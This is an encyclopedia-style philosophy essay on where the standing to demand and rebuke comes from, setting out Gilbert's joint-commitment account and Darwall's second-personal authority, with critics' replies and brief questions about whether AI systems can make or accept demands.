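# The standing to demand and rebuke: joint commitment, second-personal authority and AI systems

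## What it means to have standing to demand or rebuke

Standing to demand is the authority to demand an action of someone. Standing to rebuke is the authority to call someone to account for failing to do what they owed. "Standing" has much the same meaning in court, where a judge may dismiss a well-founded complaint because the wrong person brought it. Philosophers of rights and moral responsibility agree that some people have this authority and others lack it, but they disagree about where it comes from. The question is primarily about people, but it now also arises for AI systems because they can easily produce the words of a demand or an apology.

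Suppose Daniel promised to repay Ruth on Friday the two hundred pounds she lent him. On Friday she meets him in the street and says, "Give me the money." Ten minutes later a man with a gun says the same thing. Daniel may well pay the robber and put Ruth off, but only Ruth has the standing to demand the money. If Daniel refuses her, she can rebuke him and he owes her an answer. If he escapes the robber, the robber may be furious but has no grounds to reproach him. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (2015) gives a similar example in *Joint Commitment*, where an armed robber makes a demand in the loose sense but lacks the standing to make one in the strict sense. She calls what Ruth has a demand-right, which is the standing to demand an action of a particular person and to rebuke that person for not doing it.

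Joel Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, had made the same distinction with the example of a highwayman, who demands his victim's money but hardly claims it as rightfully his. Honest people can also differ in standing. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, Feinberg observed, any bystander can claim *that* the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones, or someone who speaks for Jones, can claim the money.

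### Demands, requests, threats and commands

A hold-up can look like a threat, an order or a demand. Brendan de Kenessey's dissertation on how people decide things together, *Joint Practical Deliberation* (2017), distinguishes these kinds of utterance by their effect on the hearer's own decision. In a request, the speaker proposes something and waits for the hearer to agree. A threat attaches a penalty to one of the hearer's options, as in "read my favourite book, or I won't watch your favourite film". The hearer still weighs the options, so "I'll take that under consideration" is a sensible reply to a threat, as it is to advice, but it could only be a joke in reply to a demand or a command. Demands and commands purport to settle the question, and a hearer who still treats it as open has already rejected them.

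In *What Is the Problem with Authority*, David Owens describes a robber who orders a cashier at gunpoint to hand over the money, intending to give the cashier a reason to do so. The cashier does have a reason, but it is fear of the gun, and it lasts only while the threat does.

A command can create an obligation, while a demand made with standing presupposes one. In one of de Kenessey's cases, a sergeant walks through a mess hall, picks a soldier at random and orders fifty push-ups. The soldier had no reason to leave his lunch until the sergeant gave the order, and if he asks why he should, "Because I said so" is a complete answer. In another case, a walker on a beach sees a man stamping on a child's sand castle and shouts, "Stop that at once!" The walker cannot give the sergeant's answer, because the man already had decisive reason to stop. If the man says he will stop only because the walker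 told him to, he has missed the point. Commands also require an office of some kind, and they are limited to what that office covers. A head chef can give the sous chef orders in the restaurant but has no authority over the sous chef's kitchen at home.

In *On the normative impact of demanding, a hohfeldian interpretation*, Nascimento (2025) argues that demanding payment of an existing debt does two things. It gives a debtor who had decided not to pay an occasion to reconsider, and it gives him a new reason to weigh when he does. The philosopher Carl Wellman, whose theory Nascimento discusses, thought that breaking a promise after the promisee has demanded performance also expresses contempt for the promisee. On either view, Ruth's demand may make Daniel's default worse, but he already owed her before she made it.

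A person can have a good reason to act without anyone else having the standing to insist on it. De Kenessey says he ought to read *Anna Karenina*, but nobody can demand that he do so. Anybody can demand that he leave a child's sand castle alone. In other cases, only some people have standing. If the sink is full of dirty dishes, his partner, who has done far more than her share of the cleaning, can demand that he wash them. Their neighbour George, who has overheard the whole grievance and knows every relevant fact, would be right to advise him to wash them but has no standing to demand it.

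Having a stake in what someone does does not give a person standing to demand it either. In de Kenessey's example, his friend Jane would love to see him at a conference several hours' drive away, and all things considered he ought to go, yet she cannot demand that he go. He explains that the reasons he and Jane share would not be enough on their own, and that he ought to go only because the trip would also benefit his research. This explanation is part of a larger theory, on which a demand is a proposal for a joint decision, but the verdict about Jane is plausible even if one rejects that theory.

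### Having standing and being right to use it

A person can have standing to make a demand and still be wrong to make it. Gilbert says explicitly that someone may have a demand-right to an action without being justified, in the circumstances, in demanding it. If Ruth asks for her money at the funeral of Daniel's father, she has as much standing as she had in the street, but she acts callously. In de Kenessey's graver example, a slave's demand for freedom would be entirely fitting, but she should probably not make it because it would only bring her more abuse.

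A person can have standing to demand something without demanding it. On Feinberg's account, someone can have a claim without knowing it, or can decline to press it for fear that the courts are corrupt. People can also make demands they have no standing to make. Suppose a passer-by poses as a desperate creditor's lawyer and bluffs a rich debtor into paying. That may have been the best thing to do overall, but the passer-by had no standing to demand the money.

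This is why people can answer a rebuke in different ways. Someone who says "That's none of your business" challenges the rebuker's standing. Someone who says "Not in front of the children" accepts that standing but objects to how it is being used. Someone who says "I never promised" denies the obligation that both the standing and its use depend on.

### Obligations owed to someone

The natural explanation of why Ruth can demand the money and George cannot demand clean dishes is that Daniel owes the money *to Ruth*. Julian Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, imagines having promised to help Stephanie move house. Breaking the promise would be wrong, and it would also wrong Stephanie. Cutting down a redwood just for fun, an example Jonker takes from T. M. Scanlon, is plausibly wrong too, but it wrongs nobody in particular. The promise creates a directed obligation, meaning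 one owed to a particular person. Stephen Darwall, a philosopher who works on questions related to Gilbert's, calls this a bipolar obligation. The duty to spare the redwood is a plain duty, which the logger has whether or not he owes it to anyone.

A directed obligation gives the person to whom it is owed some control over it. In Feinberg's example, if Nip has a right against Tuck, Nip may claim what is due, complain if it does not arrive, or release Tuck from the obligation. A duty described as a duty "to" someone does not always give that person this control. Some moral and religious systems teach that the rich have a duty "to the poor" to be charitable, but, as Nascimento points out, few who teach this think the poor can do more than ask or beg for charity; they cannot demand it as a creditor demands payment. A reader who believes that the poor have a right to relief will reject the example,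 but will presumably also hold that the poor can demand relief, and so will accept the connection between having a right and having the standing to demand.

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld gave the classic account of how rights and duties are connected. If X has a right against Y that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty toward X to stay off, and Hohfeld called the right and the duty equivalent. Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, takes this literally and treats them as one relation under two descriptions. Feinberg likewise wrote that a creditor's right and a debtor's duty are the same relation from "two different vantage points", but he added that the right is somehow more basic, since the debtor has the duty because something is due to the creditor.

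Hohfeld's equivalence leaves open what the relation consists in. Gilbert notes that most theorists of rights analyze a directed duty as a plain duty plus something else, such as the duty's serving the right-holder's interests or the right-holder's having the power to enforce or waive it. She thinks this "duty-plus" assumption may well be mistaken. On her view, Daniel's duty to Ruth is the same thing as Ruth's standing to demand the money, described from his side. Frances Kamm has voiced concerns about this view in *A Note on Margaret Gilbert's Rights and Demands*.

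Jonker doubts that the standing to demand can identify the person to whom an obligation is owed, because third parties often may demand too, and it is good that they do when the victim is too timid to speak up. He looks instead at what follows the wrong, when the person wronged is the proper recipient of the apology and the one who can forgive. The sand castle example partly supports him, since a stranger can demand that the man stop stamping, but the man owes his apology to the child. Anyone who wants to define directed obligation by the standing to demand must therefore say either that the stranger lacks this standing or that the stranger's standing differs in kind from the child's.

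### A society without claims

Feinberg asked what a world would lack if its people had duties but could not claim anything. In his imagined world, Nowheresville, people are as kind as human nature allows. They have duties and take them seriously, but these are duties only in the sense of things they must do. A motorist who runs a red light there breaks the law but wrongs nobody, and when two cars collide, neither driver has a "right to complain". Servants who work well deserve a reward and usually get one, but they do not feel aggrieved if they don't, because the master did not have to give it.

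He even allows promises, loans and marriages, provided that people owe the resulting obligations to God or to a sovereign rather than to each other. He remarks that small children go through a similar stage. A boy who has kicked his brother will gladly apologize to his father but balks at apologizing to his brother, because that would admit that his brother is someone he can wrong.

The inhabitants may use force or trickery to get what they want, but they never make claims, because it does not occur to them to demand something as their due. Feinberg thought this a grave loss, since in his view claiming sustains self-respect, and human dignity may be nothing more than the recognisable capacity to assert claims. His story shows that people can be as benevolent and conscientious as one likes and still lack standing. It makes a weaker case that they are worse off without it, because that depends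 on tying self-respect very closely to claims, and a person might respect herself for her courage or her work. Feinberg allows as much when he describes people who have no concept of rights but are still proud of what they deserve.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture on free will, looked at what people feel towards one another, rather than at what they are in a position to say, as Feinberg did. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt just as much as if he did it in contempt, but the contempt will make you resent him in a way the accident will not. Philosophers now count resentment, along with gratitude, forgiveness, indignation and guilt, among the reactive attitudes, through which people hold one another and themselves responsible. On Strawson's account, these attitudes rest on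 a constant expectation, which he calls a demand, that others show us some degree of goodwill or regard.

People plead against resentment in two ways. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" excuse the act but still treat the man as someone of whom we may demand things. "He's only a child" asks us to see the agent himself differently, and we then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards him: we regard him as something to manage, handle, cure or train. We can fight, talk to or even negotiate with such a person, but we cannot quarrel or reason with him. We can also see normal adults this way for a while, as a refuge from the strains of dealing with them. *Freedom and Resentment* holds that nobody could live entirely like that, because involvement with others is part of the framework of human life and is not open to review.

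A trainer's sharp word has worked if the behaviour changes, but someone who rebukes another person wants them to acknowledge that the rebuke is warranted and that the rebuker had the authority to make it. Someone who pays a debt only because he dreads a scene has changed his behaviour without acknowledging either. Strawson describes something close to this acknowledgement when he says that to ask for forgiveness is to admit that others might properly resent the attitude one showed, and to repudiate that attitude.

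Resentment is different from rebuke, since Ruth can resent Daniel silently or rebuke him calmly. Gilbert also distinguishes demanding and rebuking from complaining and blaming. A neighbour who hears about the unpaid loan may well think less of Daniel and still have no standing to rebuke him.

### Four questions to ask of any being

Talk of "standing" can therefore run together several things, and it is safer to ask about them one at a time:

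1. Can this being make demands with standing?
2. Can others, with standing, make demands of it?
3. Can it rebuke, with standing, someone who fails to do what he or she owes?
4. Can it accept a rebuke?

The answers can differ. A six-year-old whose father has promised her a trip to the zoo can demand the trip and rightly protest when he cancels it, even though adults still make large allowances when she breaks her own promises. With AI systems, the answers are even easier to confuse. A chatbot can produce the sentence "You promised", just as the robber could produce "Give me the money", but the words don't confer authority in either case. A company can correct its system's mistakes without demanding anything of it in the sense in which Ruth demands her money from Daniel. And if a system replies "You're right, I'm sorry" and then does better, we would see the same change in behaviour whether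 it had accepted a rebuke or merely responded to training.

Gilbert argues that people gain the standing to demand and rebuke by making a joint commitment together, which entitles each of them to hold the others to it. Darwall argues that free and rational persons have this standing simply as persons, because they have second-personal authority over one another, which is the authority to address demands to others and hold them accountable.

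## Gilbert's argument from acting together

Gilbert's case for joint commitment starts from an example of two people walking together. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta has the standing to demand an explanation, to demand that he start walking again, and to rebuke him for stopping. A bystander may find the scene odd, or even hope that José gets to the bank, but it is far from obvious that the bystander has the standing to do any of these things. If Marta had stopped, José would have had the same standing towards her.

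Marta need not use this standing. José may feel ill, and asking whether anything is wrong would be kinder and probably more effective. Her standing also doesn't depend on the errand being important. Abe Roth (2018), in *Interpersonal Obligation in Joint Action*, describes two people patching a leaking cistern. An outsider might have a duty to help them because there is a drought, or because she has promised someone she would. The two doing the repair have an obligation simply because they are doing it together, and on Gilbert's view they would have one even if they were only taking a stroll.

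Gilbert holds that the following statements all describe the same relation between Marta and José:

1. Marta has the standing to demand that José go on walking.
2. Marta has the standing to rebuke José if he doesn't.
3. José has an obligation to Marta to go on walking.
4. José owes it to Marta to go on walking.
5. Marta has a right against José that he go on walking.

She thinks the first two are the clearest, because people use "right", "owe" and "obligation" in many ways. She sets aside institutions, where someone may have something like the standing to demand without something like the standing to rebuke, or the reverse.

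If the five statements are equivalent, we cannot infer from José's obligation to Marta what he morally ought to do. Gilbert accepts this consequence. Suppose they were on their way to rob the bank. José would still owe it to Marta to keep walking, since she could still demand this of him as her partner. Morally, though, she should not make the demand and he should not comply. He might still comply to avoid her reproaches or because he doesn't want to let her down.

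### Four features of acting together

Marta and José have directed obligations to each other, and Gilbert thinks a theory of acting together should explain these and three other features.

*Concurrence* is the condition that someone acting together with others needs their agreement to leave, unless the parties have arranged otherwise. If José announces "I'm going back home", Marta may well feel that he should have got her agreement first. But if Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they arrange to stroll together only for as long as it suits them both, she can stop whenever she likes.

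Gilbert uses *disjunction* to mean that people can have a goal together that none of them has personally. Suppose Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway to the bank so that she and José will give up, and José plans to complain about his knee for the same reason. Gilbert thinks that getting to the bank is still their collective goal. In an earlier example, from *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert 2009), Ned and Olive set out to hike to the top of a hill, and each privately decides to go only halfway. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go. Olive says that they intend to go to the top, and Gilbert finds nothing false in her answer.

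The last feature, *motivational sufficiency*, is that a collective goal is enough to explain what a participant does. "We are storming the Bastille" explains why I am rushing forward, whether or not I personally want it to fall.

### What a joint commitment is

Gilbert starts with personal decisions and builds up to joint commitments. In one example, Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then criticises herself. She may have chosen the café on a whim, but she had not changed her mind, so she has made a mistake. By deciding, Sophia gave herself sufficient reason to go, meaning that she ought to go, all else being equal. She could have cancelled the decision at any time by changing her mind.

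A joint commitment is of the same general kind, except that two or more people impose it on themselves together. Gilbert distinguishes the psychological process that creates it from its normative product.

In the basic case, each party openly expresses personal readiness to enter the commitment with the others, and this is common knowledge among them, which means roughly that each knows everyone has done so, knows that the others know it, and so on. Bob says "Shall we dance?", Lily says "Yes! Let's", and they are jointly committed to dancing together. People can also express readiness without words. When Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, they exchange pleased glances and start working out the details. Gilbert thinks they now share an intention, although they never made an agreement.

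Bob must actually be ready for the commitment as well as express readiness for it. He and Lily each express readiness for a single commitment that binds them both. If they instead exchanged conditional offers, with Bob saying that he will dance if Lily will, they would make two personal commitments, and each could drop his or her own.

In the non-basic case, a new joint commitment depends on an earlier one. If Jane says to Tom "You decide where we go" and he agrees, Tom can commit them both to a destination on his own. Jane doesn't have to express readiness for that destination, because she has already expressed readiness for the arrangement that lets Tom choose it.

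A joint commitment constrains the parties "as one". There is something they ought to do collectively, all else being equal, and one party's wish to do otherwise is not enough to change that. This is the same non-moral "ought" that Sophia violated. Each party then has an individual commitment to act in a way that, combined with what the others do, fulfils the joint commitment. If our goal is to give the spare room a single coat of paint and you have just painted one wall, I shouldn't paint it again.

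In Gilbert's terms, the painters are jointly committed to endorse a goal *as a body*. This means they are to imitate, as far as they can through their separate actions, a single agent with that goal. She does not believe that their commitment creates a group mind. On her definition, people act together when each acts in light of such a commitment to help fulfil it.

Three of the four features follow fairly directly. Marta and José can share a goal that neither has personally, because the goal consists in their joint commitment and not in their private aims. Neither can drop it alone without fault, because they can only cancel the commitment together. It can move each of them to act, because each is under a constraint that neither can lift alone, and may have to face the other's rebukes. The fourth feature, directed obligation, needs further argument, because showing that José is constrained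 does not by itself show that he owes Marta anything. Gilbert says explicitly that these are separate claims.

### From co-authorship to standing

To connect the two, Gilbert borrows an idea from Feinberg, who observed that a right-holder demands something *as his own*. In her 2009 article she applied this to actions. If Queenie and Rom are walking to the shops together and Queenie dawdles, Rom can tell her to hurry because her keeping up already belongs to him, in some intuitive sense, before she does it. When she does it, he finally receives what was his. By 2022 Gilbert admits that Feinberg's idea is not very helpful by itself, and she explains it through the making of the commitment. The argument runs as follows:

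1. To demand an action with standing is to demand it as, in some sense, one's own.
2. People who make a joint commitment together determine how each of them ought to act, all else being equal.
3. Each party is therefore a co-author of the constraint on all of them.
4. A co-author of such a constraint is in a position to call to order any party who is about to ignore it, and in this sense can demand that party's action as his or her own.
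5. So each party has the standing to demand that the others conform, and each owes it to the others to do so.

In Gilbert's illustration, Anna tells Marco not to walk away, and he asks what entitles her to say so. Anna can reply that she joined him in committing them both to wait until Roberta arrived, and add, "That puts me in a position to call you to order!" Her reply sounds natural, but Marco might accept that they made the commitment together and still ask why that gives Anna any authority over him. Gilbert has to answer that question at step 4.

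Helping to create a constraint doesn't always give a person special standing to enforce it. Suppose two neighbours persuade the council to pass a by-law requiring everyone in their street to clear the snow. Both helped bring about a rule that binds them, but if one doesn't clear his snow, the other seems to have no more standing to rebuke him than anyone else in the street. Gilbert could reply that the neighbours only prompted the council to make the by-law, whereas Marta and José created their commitment by their own wills alone. That is a fair reply, but it limits step 4 to cases where the parties' wills are the whole source of the constraint.

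Another difficulty is that Marta and José created the constraint together. If its creators own the actions it requires, then, as Roth argues, José seems to owe his walking to the pair of them, and it is unclear why he would owe it to Marta. Gilbert came close to conceding this in a 2006 book, writing that a party makes the demand "in the name of this creator" and not in his own name. But a club treasurer can demand a member's subscription in the name of the club, even though the member owes the money to the club and not to the treasurer. On this reading, the argument supports the statements about Marta's standing better than those about what José owes her, which casts doubt on whether the two are equivalent. The argument also suits team efforts better than promises. Someone who drops out of a relay has let the team down, but Daniel owes the two hundred pounds to Ruth, not to Ruth and himself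 together.

The talk of ownership raises a further problem, because owners can usually transfer what they own, but Marta can't sell José's walking to a stranger so that he now owes it to the stranger. Roth points out that if this kind of ownership can't be transferred, the reason is presumably either morality or some larger social body that sets the rules. Gilbert can't easily appeal to either, because she says these obligations are not moral and she wants to explain larger social bodies by joint commitments. She would lose little by dropping ownership and relying on authorship alone.

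A more promising defence of step 4 starts from the control that each party has. Sophia can cancel her lunch plan whenever she likes, but José can't cancel the walk without Marta, so whether he is still bound to go on is partly up to her and not up to any bystander. Roth suggests that this kind of control is one way to understand why an obligation is owed to a particular person. Gopal Sreenivasan makes a related point in his review of Gilbert's 2018 book *Rights and Demands* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He describes demanding performance as the reverse side of the power to waive it, since someone who demands an action is pointedly declining to let the other person off. On this version, Marta can make the demand in her own name because releasing José was up to her and she hasn't done so.

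The defence depends on the rule that nobody can leave a joint commitment unilaterally, which Roth thinks is too strict. Guests at a large reception drift from one conversation to another without asking permission, and nobody blames them. He suggests that people may leave a joint activity for a good reason, perhaps with a warning or an apology. If he is right, Marta can still demand that José give his reason, but she can't always demand that he keep walking.

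### Can people will a constraint into existence?

Sreenivasan points out that, earlier in the argument, Gilbert assumes people can create obligations, or at least constraints, by an act of will. She defines "commitments of the will" as having this power, and thereby assumes that such commitments exist. David Hume denied that anyone could create a new obligation by willing it. Gilbert replies that Hume was thinking of moral obligations, and hers are of a different kind. Sreenivasan grants that there is a further kind of "ought", neither moral nor institutional, but objects that Gilbert doesn't explain why this difference would answer Hume's doubt.

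Gilbert's example of Sophia, who decides to go to Cafe Rosso but walks the wrong way, partly answers the objection that an act of will can't affect what a person ought to do. Decisions already give people reasons, so Sophia only has to decide to go there to have a reason to go. Gilbert doesn't claim that Sophia makes this true of decisions in general. Most people will agree that she makes a mistake when she walks the wrong way, so it isn't absurd to suppose that an act of will makes some difference to what a person ought to do.

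Sophia's case is very different from Marta's, though. Seumas Miller, reviewing a collection of Gilbert's essays, observes that the "ought" in a case like Sophia's is a thin one, concerned with whether people succeed in doing what they set out to do. Sophia has made an error, but nobody has a right to have her carry out her decision. Joint commitments are supposed to create rights and obligations, and the example of a personal decision doesn't show how they could.

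Miller and Roth both ask how expressions of readiness become a commitment. If I tell you that I am ready to commit myself, you learn about my state of mind, but I don't seem to have committed myself yet. Roth considers a reply on Gilbert's behalf, that once everyone has openly expressed readiness, certain obligations simply hold between them, and the joint commitment consists in those obligations. That would answer the question, but Gilbert wants the joint commitment to explain the obligations, and it can't do so if it consists in them.

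Thomas Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, is more sympathetic. He compares being jointly committed with having promised, which consists in having made a promise that hasn't yet been kept or withdrawn. No one objects that philosophers can't say what having promised is made of, and he thinks no one should raise that objection to joint commitment either. His comparison answers the complaint that joint commitments are mysterious, but it doesn't help explain why they bind people. Gilbert explains promises as joint commitments, so she can't take the binding force of promises for granted.

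The strength of the intuition still counts in Gilbert's favour. Sreenivasan describes this part of her case as an intuitive judgement plus an explanation of it, and he accepts that joint commitment is a plausible source of standing, given her assumptions. A reader can agree that Lily may protest if Bob walks off in the middle of the dance and still think that Gilbert hasn't fully explained why.

### Shared plans without built-in obligations

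Michael Bratman, Gilbert's main opponent on this subject, thinks people can act together without owing each other anything. On his 1993 account, you and I share an intention to paint the house if each of us intends that we paint it, each of us intends that we do so because of our two intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge between us. He later added, among other things, that each of us will keep the intention only as long as the other does. None of these conditions mentions rights or obligations.

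Bratman has offered several cases in which the obligations seem to be missing. In one, two singers value their duets, but each has announced that she reserves the right to change her mind. Gilbert replies that the singers have made a side-agreement to proceed as if they had no obligations to one another. In another case, I threaten to blow up your house unless you agree to play tennis with me tomorrow, and you say "Okay, let's do it!" Bratman thinks I am not entitled to your turning up. Gilbert thinks you owe me the game, although you may be right to stay away and I may be wrong to rebuke you.

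The reply about tennis is hard to accept. Gilbert's armed robber has no standing to demand the money, but by her reasoning he would apparently gain that standing if he forced his victim to agree to a joint plan for handing the money over. She can say that this standing is worth very little, since the robber ought never to use it. The duet case raises a different problem. If the singers can set their obligations aside and still sing together, something other than those obligations seems to make it a duet. Roth raises the same worry about concurrence, since whatever makes an activity joint when the parties are free to leave might also make it joint when they are not.

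*Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (Michael Bratman, 2022) replies to the story of Marta and José. Bratman argues that our ordinary idea of acting together combines a rough understanding of the activity with a rough understanding of what the participants normally owe each other. Gilbert builds the second into the first, but Bratman wants to keep them separate. He says that if Marta and José each secretly intend to sabotage the walk, their intentions will explain why it breaks down, so they don't have the kind of shared intention that explains how people coordinate. Their agreement may still give each of them grounds to criticise the other, but to establish that, we would have to defend some norm about what people owe each other after such dealings.

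Bratman has the stronger argument about explaining behaviour, because a "collective goal" that both parties are working to defeat doesn't explain much of what they do. Miller gives a case that also counts against Gilbert. John and Mary, two strangers in adjacent locked hotel rooms, can each get a chocolate bar from a machine in the wall between them if both insert their keys within five minutes. Both know this, and each knows that the other knows, but they cannot communicate. If a fly distracts John and he misses his chance, Mary will be annoyed, but he doesn't seem to have broken any obligation to her. Gilbert could deny that they were acting together in her sense, but if they were, people can act together without a joint commitment.

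Neither Miller's case nor Bratman's account of shared plans shows where standing comes from when people have it. I can drop a personal intention whenever I like, and intending to paint the house with you doesn't mean I owe you my help. Bratman would add moral principles, such as T. M. Scanlon's principle that, roughly, if you deliberately assure someone that you will do something, you must do it unless they consent to your not doing it. Gilbert objects that such a principle shows at most that José morally ought to keep walking, not that Marta may demand it as hers. She adds that if Queenie announced that she was going no further, Rom could object simply that they were on their way to the shops. Gilbert thinks this would completely explain why Queenie needed his agreement, and it mentions neither assurances nor anyone's reliance on them.

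### Roth's alternative

Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, agrees with Gilbert that moral principles miss something, but explains it differently. He takes up Gilbert's example of Jack and Sue walking together, in which Jack goes too fast for Sue. Anyone might criticise Jack, but a stranger would only be commenting, while Sue's criticism is part of the walk, much as someone assembling a shelf might mutter "no, that goes there" and move the piece. Roth calls Jack's commitment to Sue *contralateral*, meaning that it runs from one participant to another.

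Roth argues that Scanlon's principle doesn't account for these commitments. It covers people who want assurance and get it, but old friends often set off on a walk without either wanting or offering any. He also thinks consent is the wrong thing to look for. Suppose we are painting a house and you insist on going out to buy special brushes that I know won't work. I let you go so that you will find out for yourself. You have my consent, but our plans still conflict, and Roth thinks something has gone wrong in our joint activity.

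On Roth's own account, a participant can act directly on another participant's intention. If I decided this morning to go to the library, that intention settles the matter and I don't have to reconsider it this afternoon. If I then don't go because I'm lazy, I let myself down. He suggests that in a joint activity your intention can settle what I do in the same way, and that I let you down if I ignore it for no good reason.

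Roth's account explains why the failure concerns Sue in particular without appealing to a constraint that she and Jack created together. But most people's intentions don't settle what I am to do, and Roth acknowledges that he needs to say when another person's intention does. Obeying a command is the obvious case of acting on someone else's intention, but it is a poor model for two friends on a walk. Gilbert at least has an answer to why Sue's intentions count and a stranger's don't, which is that Jack and Sue have both expressed readiness to walk together.

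### Is joint commitment the only source?

So far the argument concerns joint commitment as *a* source of standing. Gilbert also conjectures that all demand-rights come from joint commitments. According to the publisher's summary of *Rights and Demands*, she holds that joint commitment is a ground of demand-rights and "may be the only ground".

Gilbert defends the conjecture mainly by elimination. She argues that none of the best-known theories of rights explains how anyone comes to have the standing to demand. Some theories allow a person to have a right without this standing, and Kamm agrees that hers does. Others, such as H. L. A. Hart's, presuppose the standing without saying where it comes from.

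An argument of this kind can't rule out explanations that nobody has proposed yet, and Sreenivasan thinks Gilbert dismisses one existing candidate too quickly. Joseph Raz held that a person has a right when their interest is enough to justify placing a duty on someone else. Sreenivasan asks why an interest that can justify imposing a duty can't also justify the apparently smaller step of letting that person demand that the duty be done. Gilbert could answer that a good reason to give people a standing doesn't show that they already have it. Even so, Sreenivasan is right that her argument only partly supports the conjecture, and critics have also offered counterexamples, including property rights. One can reject the conjecture and still accept that Marta gets her standing from a joint commitment.

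### What a party must be able to do

Gilbert's account implies that any party to a joint commitment must have certain abilities, but moral understanding is apparently not one of them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has argued that joint commitment was a decisive step in the development of human moral thinking. Gilbert replies that people may well be able to understand that they are jointly committed without having any specifically moral ideas.

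It is less clear how much else a party has to understand. Gilbert says that people who act together will understand that they have obligations to each other and that these come from what they are doing together. Roth objects that young children plainly do things together and may lack such concepts. He would require only that participants show, in how they behave, some sensitivity to having a part in a shared activity. That may be enough for acting together, but someone who is to make demands and answer them as a party needs at least a working grasp of who may insist on what. On Gilbert's account, then, a being must be able to do the following to be a party in the basic case:

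1. Be personally ready to enter a commitment with others, and not merely produce the words or gestures that normally express readiness.
2. Express that readiness openly to the others.
3. Recognise when the others have expressed theirs, and share common knowledge with them that everyone has done so.
4. Understand the commitment as a single one that binds all the parties, and that, without some special understanding, it cannot cancel alone.
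5. Treat the commitment as a sufficient reason to act, even against its own inclinations, and fit its actions to what the others do.
6. Recognise that the other parties may demand that it conform and rebuke it if it doesn't, and that it may do the same to them.

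## Darwall's argument from what a demand presupposes

Marta can demand that José keep walking because of something they did together. But people also make demands of strangers. If a man on a train is standing on your foot, you can tell him to get off it, although the two of you have no joint commitment. Stephen Darwall builds his account of standing on this kind of case. He thinks that free and rational persons have a basic authority to make demands of one another. In *From the second person*, an interview with 3:AM Magazine, he says that people already rely on this authority when they make agreements.

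### Two reasons to move a foot

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, describes two ways in which Bella might give Arnold a reason to move when he is standing on her foot. The names are from Schaab's *Moral Obligation* (2022). The first way is to get him to see that she is in pain and that her pain is a bad thing. She needn't speak, since a grimace or a whimper might be enough. If Arnold sympathises, he will think there is a reason to end the pain, but that reason applies to anyone who can help, and he just happens to be well placed. As Schaab points out, a bystander who could push Arnold's foot away would have the same reason. If Arnold could somehow reduce the number of trodden feet in the world by staying where he is, this kind of reason would even favour staying.

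Bella can instead demand that Arnold move. This gives him a reason that concerns his own conduct towards her, so he can't satisfy it by stopping other people from treading on feet elsewhere. If he accepts the reason, he must also accept that she has the authority to demand this of him, and therefore that she will have grounds for complaint if he stays put. Darwall calls such a reason *second-personal*, because it would not exist unless one person could address it to another.

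Darwall argues that the demand does more than give Arnold a stronger reason than sympathy does. He imagines a man who treats "never step on anyone's foot" as the weightiest rule there is, but who thinks he answers to nobody for keeping it, not even to God. This man reliably keeps the rule, but he would fit well into Feinberg's Nowheresville, because he doesn't believe that anyone has a right to his good behaviour. Darwall concludes that he respects the rule without respecting the people. Logical requirements are similar. A man who contradicts himself is making a mistake, but ordinarily nobody has the standing to demand that he stop. Darwall makes an exception for two people who are trying to work out with each other what to believe. He traces their standing to the goal they have taken on together, which is close to what Gilbert would say.

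*The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall 2006) gives another example, in which parents keep urging their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli. She could argue that she will be better off if they leave her diet to her. But suppose they have given full weight to the good of making one's own choices and still concluded that nagging will do her more good. Darwall thinks they are almost certainly wrong, but that this doesn't matter. What she eats is up to her, and she can demand that they stop. Most readers will take the daughter's side even though her parents are kind and might be right, which suggests that her demand doesn't depend on what is good for her.

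### Four ideas that come together

Darwall defines a second-personal reason by means of three other ideas, and he defines each of those by means of the rest. Applied to the foot, the definitions are these:

- *Authority*: Bella has authority over Arnold if and only if he has a second-personal reason to comply with her valid demands and is responsible to her for complying.
- *Accountability*: Arnold is accountable to Bella if and only if she has the authority to make some valid demand of him, which then gives him a second-personal reason to comply.
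- *Valid demand*: Bella's demand is valid if it falls within her authority over Arnold, so that he has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to her for doing so.
- *Second-personal reason*: Arnold's reason is second-personal if it consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone who has authority over him and to whom he is accountable for complying.

Darwall's definitions are deliberately circular. Anyone who accepts one of the four ideas has to accept the others, but nobody can derive any of them from premises that contain none of them. In particular, someone doesn't gain the authority to demand obedience just because it would be good if people obeyed. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, recalls Darwall's example of an expert in Chinese cooking, who can't insist that you follow his instructions even though you will make a much better meal if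 you follow them exactly.

A circle of definitions can't show that anyone has the authority it describes. The code of duelling seems to have had the same structure, since a gentleman could demand satisfaction for an insult and hold the other man to account if he refused. But the reviewer of Darwall's 2006 book *The Second-Person Standpoint* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews remarks that someone today can think "Ungentlemanly, so what?" without being mistaken. Darwall therefore needs a further argument that persons have an authority which, unlike the duellist's, nobody who makes demands can consistently reject.

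### From a demand to a shared authority

The argument concerns what Bella has to take for granted when she makes her demand. Korsgaard, in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, explains that for Darwall a demand succeeds in giving someone a reason only if it meets certain "felicity conditions", much as a registrar's words marry a couple only if both of them are free to marry. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

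1. By demanding that Arnold move, Bella purports to give him a reason that depends on her authority, and she holds him accountable for acting on it.
2. It makes sense to hold Arnold accountable only if he can recognise her authority and move his foot because of it.
3. To do that, he must be able to make the same demand of himself, and to blame himself if he ignores it without an excuse.
4. Bella must therefore assume that Arnold is competent to hold himself responsible, and she must grant him the authority to do so.
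5. She must also distinguish between directing him by a legitimate demand and merely forcing him, and accept that forcing him would violate a standing he has as a free and rational agent.
6. Arnold has this standing because he is competent to make and answer demands, and Bella is competent in the same way.
7. Bella is therefore committed to thinking that she and Arnold have an equal authority to make demands of each other, simply as free and rational persons.

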